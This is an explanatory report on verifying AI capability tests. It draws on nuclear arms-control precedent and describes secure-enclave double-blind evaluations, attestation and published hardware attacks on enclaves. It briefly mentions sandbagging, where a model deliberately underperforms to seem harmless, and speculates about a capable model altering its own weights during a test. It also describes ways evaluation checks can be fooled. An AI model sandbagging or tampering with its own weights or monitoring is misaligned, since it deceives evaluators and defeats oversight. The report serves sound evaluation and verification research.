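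| Comparison | A reference warhead or an agreed amount of material | An answer key and a pass mark | Who chose the pass mark, and why? |
| Identity | Seals, cameras and records | A hash of the file | Which file did the hash cover, and when? |
| Output | Radiation counts | Written answers, some of them hazardous | Who can read the answers? |
| Repetition | Slow and expensive | Fairly cheap | How many results will leave the machine in total? |

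### Procedures worth borrowing

In an AI test, agreeing in advance on the one result to be released mainly protects the developer, who cannot read the questions and may fear that some are meant to extract secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, proposes limiting the test's output to address this fear. If only a pass or fail leaves the machine, even a malicious question can reveal little of what the developer wants to keep secret. The program that runs the test can also send questions to the model while blocking any direct reading of the weights.

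A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 100 carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits. A model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each holds eight trillion bits, so nobody could copy it through its test scores. But one bit can answer a yes-or-no question about the developer's secrets, and $n$ pass-or-fail results can distinguish up to $2^n$ possibilities. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, raises a similar concern about monitoring AI chips. He warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports until it had better tools for analysing them.

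A fixed result limits evaluators, who often decide what to ask next from the answers they have already seen. Baker and colleagues compare three ways to run the checks. Software with every step written in advance reveals the least but requires a lot of foresight. Human auditors can adapt, but they learn something from each intermediate result and cannot forget it. AI agents could also adapt, and their memory could be wiped afterwards. The 2025 paper left open when agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so their reliability is now more in doubt than their capability.

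Both sides in arms control also learned to examine the equipment. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices for AI data centres to be simple, open-source and the same for every party, and they would let each side check a random sample closely. They would divide control of the computers that run the tests. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the machines, while the inspected party controls the room they are in, where it can block radio signals, stop people from taking storage devices out and confirm that the screens show only what they should.

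This arrangement avoids some of the old argument over who touches the equipment last. It is less suitable for classified questions, because a developer's guard watching the screens might read them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, lists "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among its best practices. A double-blind test needs that division, so that both sides can inspect the machine but only one can see the questions.

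The checking party's last-minute choice, which Marleau and colleagues wanted to keep, may be the easiest lesson to transfer. Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a developer's account of how it trained a model. The checking party picks segments of the training at random, runs them again and sees whether the results roughly match. If a fraction $f$ of the segments are false and the checking party re-runs $n$ of them, its chance of missing every false one is about

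$$(1-f)^n.$$

With 5% of the segments false and 60 re-runs, that chance is also about 5%. Sixty measurements would be a lot for one warhead, but for computers the main obstacle is cost. The formula holds only if re-running a false segment exposes it. A developer might be able to fake segments that pass, so Baker and colleagues call for further tests to catch these.

Keeping the trusted parts few and simple is much harder. Kütt and Glaser could build a barrier using a chip from the 1970s, but frontier models run on some of the most complicated processors ever made. Baker and colleagues propose moving the checking onto separate devices, which engineers could design for security instead of speed. Such devices can monitor a data centre from outside, but in a capability test both sides also have to trust whatever system runs the model.

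### Two sets of secrets

A warhead inspector usually has little to hide. The host knows what she wants to find out, and in the Princeton protocol she announces the angles she wants to measure. An evaluator who copied this design unchanged would protect the developer's model but expose the evaluation questions. Bucknall and colleagues point to a similar omission in two proposals for auditing AI models with zero-knowledge proofs, both of which assumed that the developer could see the entire audit.

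Testing an AI model may also reveal an ability that neither side knew about, whereas a host learns almost nothing new from a radiation measurement of a warhead it built. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that checks between rivals could uncover unknown properties of a model and so help one of them get ahead.

The model's written answers are a further secret because they can stay hazardous after grading, whereas nobody needs a warhead's gamma-ray count once the barrier has turned it into a green light. The developer may therefore never learn what its own model wrote.

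### No reference model

An inspector with a template can check whether an item matches a warhead she already accepts as real, but nobody has agreed on a reference model that marks the point where AI becomes dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards, and finds no comparable way to detect harm from an AI system before it happens. Some researchers try to infer what a model might do from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

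The evaluator is therefore more like an inspector who measures attributes and must choose a threshold. The 2-kilogram minimum in the Russian-built barrier at least referred to a quantity of plutonium, whereas a score of 60 out of 100 on a biology test means little until someone shows how such scores relate to real attacks. Baker and colleagues accept this limit. Even if a government verified beyond doubt that a model scored below an agreed threshold, it would still need a separate analysis to show that the threshold addressed the danger.

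A dishonest host presents a harmless object as a weapon so that he can keep the real one, whereas a dishonest developer does the opposite and presents a dangerous model as harmless. So the evaluator wants evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, while the inspector looks for evidence that a weapon is present. A model that does badly on purpose can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges of evaluation.

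### Perfect copies

Software is easier to compare than warheads because a hash shows exactly whether two files match, while inspectors always have to allow for small differences between genuine warheads.

Perry and Zhukov have taken this advantage back to the nuclear field. Their system in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* records each event in a warhead's life, such as a move or an inspection, as a commitment linked to the previous one, so neither country can rewrite the history unnoticed. Because the United States and Russia may not trust each other's cryptographic standards, the system uses hash functions from both countries and stays secure as long as at least one of the functions does. Rival states might need the same compromise if they fingerprinted AI models.

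The system still depends on honest records. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep accurate inventories, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons and because foreign intelligence might expose a false entry. A developer that submits a misleading version of its model probably takes a smaller risk.

Perfect copying also makes theft harder to notice, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from the inventory. Hidden models are also hard to find. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. In the later RAND paper, Baker and coauthors therefore propose tracking AI chips, which are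 much bulkier than the files they produce.

### The argument over the analogy

Baker wrote most of a 2023 report while a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. The report lists the objections that governments raised to nuclear inspections, including espionage, cost and national sovereignty. Reasoning from precedent, Baker concludes with "qualified optimism" that, given enough preparation, checking large AI training runs would mostly raise problems no worse than those that governments have already managed. In New START inspections, for example, soft covers hid technical details while Americans and Russians counted the warheads on each other's missiles.

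The record behind this optimism is encouraging but limited. Baker looked at three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure by the strongest verification system in each. However, neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more weapons than a treaty allowed, so the systems for limiting their arsenals have never had to detect it. Baker also concedes that nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent to checking software, which matters most in a capability test.

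Harack and colleagues are also hopeful, although they chose pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could spread training across many small data centres, algorithms would improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that treaties might have to regulate. On those assumptions, they judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. They were much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons.

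They also point out that cryptography already supports verification across the whole internet, and so dispute the common belief that digital activity is harder to verify than physical activity. Harack (2026) has since argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

Many critics of the analogy focus on its use in limiting the spread of AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology, and warns that it could inflate hopes of controlling who gets powerful models. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that tens of firms and countries are developing AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI version of the IAEA could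 restrict the technology to a few firms or countries. They matter much less to a developer and an evaluator who have already agreed to a test and need to protect their secrets while they run it.

Daley raises doubts that bear more directly on testing, and considers the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties depended partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly may see no reason to let anyone check its progress. Even when both sides are willing, fear of spying can lead the inspected side to release less information, which leaves the other side less certain. Domestic opponents can then use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which revive the fear of spying.

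Daley also argues that how much checking is enough is a political decision rather than a technical one. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, and neither number came from a seismologist. Baker gives a later example from the chief American negotiator of New START, who wrote that the treaty did not need an exchange of missile flight data. The negotiators included one anyway because some senators were determined to have it.

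In Daley's view, a zero-knowledge proof can limit what a check reveals, but someone must still decide how much risk a government should accept. Setting the pass mark in a capability test requires the same kind of decision. Daley's loop should be weaker within one country, though, because a government can settle some of the doubts by giving outside reviewers security clearances.

### A company and its own government

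A government and a company from the same country share courts and contract law, and usually both want to keep the model away from foreign spies. They can often agree to trust the same chipmaker or cloud provider. Baker and colleagues describe this kind of shared trust as a typical way to gain assurance in computer security. The remaining distrust is narrower and mostly concerns the score and possible leaks.

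The government and the developer are less equal than states in a treaty. A state that both inspects and hosts inspections has a reason to propose only rules it could accept in either role, but a developer never gets to inspect the government. Under voluntary testing, the developer can protect itself by refusing. According to Baker and colleagues, when a state refuses to cooperate in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that it is breaking the rules. An AI developer that turns down a voluntary test faces no such presumption. Bucknall and colleagues warn, however, that a badly written legal requirement to accept tests could favor the government too heavily and significantly compromise the security of models.

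A British test of an American model falls somewhere between a domestic test and one between rival states. The governments are allies, but a British official who leaked the model, or an American engineer who leaked the questions, would be in a different jurisdiction from the secret's owner.

### Rival states

When the two sides are rival governments, almost no one in the supply chain is neutral. Baker and colleagues consider a government that enlists its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers to deceive the inspector. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually plan for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. An inspector could then put little trust in a signed report from a chip that the other side had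 designed or made. A government would also be entrusting its hazard data to equipment that a rival had examined, so it would probably be very reluctant to use classified weapons questions in such a test.

Baker and colleagues think states would more readily believe that a neutral inspection body was acting in good faith, but such a body might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

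*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes creating an authority that all major powers would trust as extremely difficult. It proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips instead, with a fully open-source design that anyone could audit. States would not have to trust an institution, but they would have to confirm that the factory had built each device to the published design.

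Rivals who develop such equipment together may learn too much about each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of inspectors who visit a data centre and study its hardware and weaknesses. It also predicts that joint work would make both sides more likely to trust and use the equipment. The Trilateral Initiative chose joint development for much the same reason.

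Even a perfect test covers only the model that a state chooses to present. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings. Baker recounts that governments strengthened the inspection system only after this failure was discovered. To find undeclared AI work, Baker and colleagues propose supplementing technical checks with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and a state would struggle to keep that many people quiet. It could hide a violation more easily with a small, carefully chosen team, and such teams may become more practical as AI does more of the development work.

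## Running a test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can let a developer and an evaluator run a test without showing each other their secrets, if they both trust the company that made the computer's chip. The developer loads its model into a protected part of a rented computer, and the evaluator loads its questions. The chip's encryption should hide each side's material from the other and from the computer's owner, and reveal only the agreed result. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for such arrangements, tried this in 2024 with public stand-ins for the secret material. In 2026 it supplied the software for tests of a commercial Google model.

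### How an enclave hides its memory

Chip designers built enclaves to protect companies that rent computers from cloud providers. A provider could read a customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. In their report on the 2026 tests, Trask and colleagues call the two things at risk privacy and veracity.

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or a message on a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing on it. The decrypted data then sits in memory, where whoever runs the machine can read it. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains that a program inside an enclave can work on decrypted data while remaining shielded from the rest of the device.

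The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key and a matching public key, and it signs reports with the private key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to sign the certificates, people could no longer rely on this check.

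The chip creates a separate, temporary key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. A technician who examined the memory or the disk should therefore find only scrambled data.

Trask and colleagues claim that a cloud provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat, and that most users can assume the two have little reason to conspire. They don't claim that enclaves make cheating impossible, and researchers have broken some enclaves by attacking the hardware without the manufacturer's help.

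### What an attestation tells each side

The evaluator also needs to know which program will receive its questions, because encryption doesn't help if that program sends them to the developer. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed its report on the software. Enclaves therefore run a cut-down operating system with the keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login disabled, and their applications can send out little or nothing.

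The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly to keep the secrets safe. It includes the chip, the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system, the software that launches applications and the application itself.

The attestation covers these layers one after another. As the machine starts, each layer computes a hash of the next before handing over control. In the usual construction, the chip keeps a running value $m$ and updates it for each new layer $L$:

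$$m_{\text{new}} = H\big(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(L)\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the two strings are joined end to end. Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to any layer alters the final result, and software that loads later cannot change it back.

The chip signs a report containing the hashes and sends it to both parties. Before releasing any data, each party checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. Then it compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

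The enclave also creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The parties use this key to set up their encrypted connection, so they know they are sending their files to the software described in the report and not just to some machine that can produce a valid report.

### Why anyone must be able to rebuild the software

A hash means little to someone who doesn't know which software it identifies. Publishing the source code only partly solves this, because the processor runs a compiled version. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, and therefore different hashes, because the compiling tools may insert the date or a folder name.

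A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone who starts from the same public source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. If that hash matches the one in the attestation, the enclave is running code that people can read. Trask and colleagues note that without a reproducible build, a user can see that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software.

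Few evaluators will want to rebuild an operating system themselves, but they can ask an auditor to do it. Every honest rebuild should produce the same hash, so a single published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

An evaluator has an advantage over a warhead inspector, who can take apart spare machines but never the one that has just measured a warhead. Because copies of software are identical, the evaluator can study one for as long as it likes without touching the machine that holds the developer's secrets.

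The advantage doesn't extend to the lowest layers of software on the chip, which are secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since users already rely on the same manufacturer to sign the attestation. They add that every customer gets the same version of these layers, so a cloud operator can't prepare a special version for a particular victim. The attestation also includes the version number, which lets a user reject an outdated version with known faults.

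### Code that the other side may not read

So far the enclave protects one customer from a cloud provider, but it can also protect two customers from each other. Computer scientists often illustrate this problem with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could start an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both would read the program, check the attestation and then send in their balances.

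An AI test is harder because each side's code is partly secret too. Trask and colleagues deal with this by breaking the code into small operations. The inference code for a language model consists largely of calls to public software libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, which add and multiply large arrays of numbers. These operations are publicly known, and the secret is which ones the developer uses and in what order. The developer can therefore hide the sensitive passages of its code. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list. The list leaves out any operation that could send data out of the enclave, which should prevent the hidden code from leaking the test questions.

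The evaluator can black out its grading code in the same way, but its list of permitted operations needs an extra restriction. The grading program's output leaves the enclave by design, so the permitted operations must not let that output reveal the developer's secrets. This restriction is harder to define than a ban on network connections, because a grading program has to report something about the model.

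A list of approved operations controls where data can go but does not show that the right calculation was run. A developer could build a weakened model entirely from permitted additions and multiplications, and its score could understate what the real model can do.

### The seven steps

OpenMined's main program, PySyft, manages the submission and approval of code. Before using it with AI developers, the nonprofit used it to let outside researchers study social media companies. In one project, described by Beers and Toner, researchers examined whether the video site Dailymotion's recommendations favoured highly suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data, Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, and the researchers found that the recommendations did not disproportionately promote such videos. Dailymotion did not need an enclave because all the secret data were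 its own.

For a double-blind test, Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
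4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Both sides upload their real files and code, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with the evidence that the hidden passages use only approved operations, and sends its approval.
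7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed. It then shuts down.

The mock versions let people write and test code without seeing the real versions. A mock question set might have the same columns and file format as the classified one but contain only invented text. If the grading program works on the mock set, it should also work on the real set.

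In the 2024 trial, the model and the questions entered the enclave only after both sides had approved the code. The newer list of steps puts the upload before the approval, so each side's secrets are already inside while the other side is still deciding. Until then, the secrets' safety depends on the enclave's basic software, which both sides checked in the third step.

A developer's power to switch off the enclave is less worrying than a warhead host's power to look at the detectors before the inspector does. The host can hold back an unwelcome result, but a developer who hasn't seen any answers doesn't know whether it is stopping a good result or a bad one. The evaluator still loses its test if the developer stops the enclave.

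Joint approval gives the developer a stronger power, to refuse the test entirely. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's system let the owners of AI systems approve or deny every question researchers wanted to ask. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would prefer to decline.

### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined first tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The trial used an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support this kind of protection. Large AI models do most of their calculation on GPUs, so an enclave limited to a computer's main processor would be far too slow. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, on a computer with an AMD main processor.

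The test used public material instead of either organisation's real secrets. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, for the institute's confidential data. Each organisation kept its files on its own server and supplied a mock version. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, then submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run.

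Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation. After the run, the results went to the researcher who had started it, and the enclave deleted what remained and shut down.

Writing and approving the test together took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. People's deliberations took up about 96% of that time. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of that was reportedly due to immature software, since the GPU's protection slows calculation by less than 5%.

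Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and questions were in the enclave. That is consistent with the first-hand timing of 71 seconds, but the first-hand figure is better to cite because "under two hours" could make the computation seem about a hundred times slower than it was.

Both figures come from a trial with five questions and a 2019 model, which put almost no load on an H100, so they are a poor guide to how long a real test would take. The 28 minutes also exclude the weeks or months that lawyers and security staff might need before the call. Trask and colleagues listed the time each organisation needed for approvals as one of their measures but published no figure for it.

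The trial also lacked some of the secrecy. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's test code, although not the questions. Neither mattered because the trial used public stand-ins. It showed that a company and a government institute could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave. But OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial left out the central milestone of protecting both sides' real secrets.

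### A Google model in Google's cloud

Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that it had let two outside groups test one of its proprietary models in this way. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the aim was to stop test questions from reaching the developer. They add that the method could become particularly important for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by governments.

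The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap version of Gemini that Google had already released to the public. Its weights were a real secret because Google had never published them, but their theft would have harmed Google much less than the theft of its best unreleased model.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first test. It used questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote them had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and the questions were not widely shared even within the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards.

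AILuminate mostly tests whether a model responds safely to harmful requests, not how much a model without safeguards could help an expert build a weapon. The pilot therefore tried out the setup for a dangerous capability test without running one.

The test used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, on a machine with an Intel processor. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, where its usual software for running Gemini answered the questions. That software communicated with the rest of the enclave through a channel that only programs on the same machine can use.

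AVERI encrypted the questions before the test. Afterwards it decrypted the questions and the model's answers, and its own staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran another test, using its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined writes that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses in either test, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

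AVERI's staff read Flash Lite's full answers, whereas a diagram in the technical report by Trask and colleagues shows only aggregate figures leaving the enclave. The answers revealed little new about the model, because any customer could already ask it questions. A developer might be less willing to release full answers from a helpful-only model, because those answers could contain dangerous instructions.

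Neither the technical report nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give any scores, and the report also omits how many questions the evaluators asked and how long the tests took. Its figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from an earlier NVIDIA publication, not from the pilots. The pilots are therefore evidence that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave and could get a result out, but they provide no public evidence about how safe the model is.

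### What the pilots left open

The technical report concedes three gaps, and all of them increased how much the evaluators had to trust Google.

The approved list did not cover all of Google's code. Gemini relies on some of Google's own software, and rewriting the model to use only public libraries would have taken too much engineering work for the project. AVERI therefore could not confirm that every hidden passage used only approved operations. It knew and accepted this beforehand, which was probably reasonable for benchmark questions, but the risk would be much greater with hazard data.

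Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outside parties have validated the process that produces the hashes from the code. But that process uses private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical file. AVERI could see that the enclave was running the version Google had approved, but could not independently confirm that this version came from the published code.

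The remaining gap is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator would prefer to check the chip's signature directly or use a service with no stake in the test.

Each gap is more serious because Google was both the developer and the cloud provider. Enclaves are supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud provider, and OpenMined wrote in its account of the 2024 trial that either party could host one on its own cloud. That works if the other party can check the attestation and the software for itself. In 2026 the evaluators relied on Google for part of each check while trying to keep their questions secret from Google. Microsoft had no stake in the result of the 2024 trial, but the secrets used in that trial were fake.

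There is no sign that Google looked at the questions or tried to. However, in the developer's announcement, Isaac and colleagues write that the method eliminates the compromise between exposing the questions and exposing the weights, which goes further than the evidence. The pilots reduced the compromise a good deal, and the technical report, which Google employees helped write, describes what remained more candidly.

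Trask and colleagues say later work will return to these problems. They also speculate that an enclave could help contain a very capable model during a cybersecurity test. If the model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. That would require continual checks during the test because, according to the report's account of remote logins, a hash taken when the software loads does not reveal later changes.

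### Government interest

Neither the 2024 trial nor the 2026 pilots used classified data. A government that wanted to use classified questions would first have to decide whether it could accept holding them in encrypted memory in a commercial cloud or needed an enclave on a computer already cleared for secret work. Its staff would also need a secure place to decrypt and grade the answers.

The US government has begun to study the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March, five months before Google DeepMind's announcement. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. The notice lists national security, intellectual property and data protection as possible reasons for confidentiality.

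The agreement covers research and does not commit any developer to a test. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI's effects, such as its effects on the workforce and productivity. These may be sensible places to start, because a mistake with confidential business data would do less harm than a mistake with weapons questions. NIST's choice of examples also suggests that classified tests in enclaves were not an immediate goal.

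### Looking inside the model

The 2026 pilots gave evaluators only the model's written answers. Some evaluators also want to examine the calculations that produce those answers, because they may find a fault there that can't be seen in the answers. Developers are especially reluctant to allow this.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an enclave design by Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The design gives the evaluator limited access to the model's internals. The evaluator can record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works, or alter them to see how its answers change. The evaluator can also see which parts of a large model handle a given question. Controls on outgoing data restrict and record what the evaluator takes away.

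Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters whose weights are public. The model ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs while vllm-lens, a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, recorded its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that turning on the enclave's protection slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. They have a commercial interest in the method because they work for Tinfoil, the company that hosted the test, but they explain in some detail what causes the slowdown.

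A GPU needs instructions from the computer's main processor, and producing one word or part of a word can take hundreds of them. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence and replays it with a single command. The tool can't copy the activations during a replay, so it turns recording off and the main processor sends every instruction separately. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but its messages to and from the main processor must be encrypted, which adds a small delay. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, sending the instructions separately means this delay occurs hundreds of times instead of once.

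Their measurements for one set of runs show the effect:

| Set-up | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Replay switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Replay off, activations recorded | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Switching off the replay, rather than the enclave, caused most of the delay. Compared with ordinary unprotected use, recording activations took about 3.5 times as long without protection and about 4.9 times as long with it. The slowdown from protection alone was slightly smaller for GLM-5.1, at 6.7% in ordinary use and 33.4% while recording. McCann-Sayles and Verma think engineers could recover some of the time by switching off the replay only for the layers under examination.

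An evaluator could probably tolerate a test that takes five times as long. The harder problem is that the numbers recorded from a model's internals can expose the architecture that the developer wants to hide. GLM-5.1's architecture was already public, so the trial could not show whether a developer would accept this exposure.

### More processors and more people

The largest models will not fit on the single GPU that Google DeepMind used. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone. That would fill at least thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s, and running the model takes more memory. Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. Their next goal is a cluster with encrypted connections between machines, combined with a method of running code that hides the model's architecture.

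Pour Demain's eight GPUs are a step in that direction, but a large cluster creates new ways for information to leak. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model even if nobody can read the messages, and researchers still have to address this problem. Beers and Toner were more optimistic a few months later, writing that scaling up would take significant engineering but that the basic research problems had been solved. The earlier warning seems more persuasive, because neither the 2024 trial nor the 2026 pilots tested a cluster.

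The organisations would also have to agree on who pays for the machines and how to track the progress of a long test. OpenMined has run into less obvious problems in its projects, such as partners who update their software at different times or whose security teams refuse to open a new path through the firewall.

Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power. Participants in the 2024 trial had found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock that web browsers showed beside a secure address, which is also a goal in the 2026 report. A browser can show a simple padlock because its makers have already decided which organisations to trust to vouch for websites. Developers and evaluators would have to make a similar decision about who vouches for the software in an enclave, and a government with classified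 questions may want to make that decision itself.

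## What an enclave asks both sides to trust, and how enclaves have failed

Besides the software, the two sides of a double-blind test have to trust the companies that made the chips, the people who run the machine and the services that check its attestation. Since 2025 researchers have broken enclaves from both main processor makers, Intel and AMD, in one case with hardware that cost less than 50 euros. The makers have released firmware updates for many of the faults but have mostly declined to address attacks by people with physical access to the machine, so an enclave protects secrets much less well from its host than from outsiders.

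### Who has to behave

| Part of the system | What can happen if it fails | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Leaked chip secrets or signing keys let someone pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave | Both secrets and the result |
| Cloud operator | Staff attack the hardware, or stop the test | Both secrets and the result in an attack; only the result if they stop the test |
| Attestation service | It approves a machine that has no protection | Both secrets and the result |
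| Firmware | An attacker reads or changes protected memory from below the operating system | Both secrets and the result |
| Operating system | Someone logs in, or an unapproved program runs | Both secrets and the result |
| Developer's approved code | It sends the questions out, or runs a weakened model | The evaluator's secret or the result |
| Evaluator's approved code | It hides details of the model in its output, or grades wrongly | The developer's secret or the result |
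| Reviewers | They approve code with one of these faults | Whatever that code exposes or distorts |

Who gets the secrets when an enclave is broken depends largely on who runs the machine. A developer that hosts the test in its own cloud already has the weights, so a failure mainly exposes the evaluator's questions. If the government hosts the test, the weights are at risk instead. If a neutral cloud provider hosts it, the provider could get both the weights and the questions.

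Attestation alone can involve several companies. Intel's verification service checks the main processor's report but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, but the parties would have to trust whoever did. Google ran the verification service in the 2026 pilots.

### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

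In autumn 2025, two groups of academics published three attacks on the way server processors protect their memory. All three required physical access to a server.

The cheapest attack was Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. According to KU Leuven, hardware costing less than 50 euros was enough to extract sensitive information from protected Intel and AMD servers. An attacker with limited access to the motherboard could do this without leaving a trace.

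WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, captured data from Intel's SGX enclaves. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment cost of these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, both worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

The American researchers then broke the enclaves on current servers. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack that hobbyists could carry out for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and still counted as fully trusted. With such a key, they could sign a false attestation report for any computer.

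They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI software that passed the check despite having no protection. They extracted signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's newest server processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack took about 15 minutes. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest rating.

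These results undermine the assumption that a cloud provider could cheat only with the chip maker's help. Guarding one data centre is also not enough, because someone could take a key from a server they own and use it to make another computer look like an enclave.

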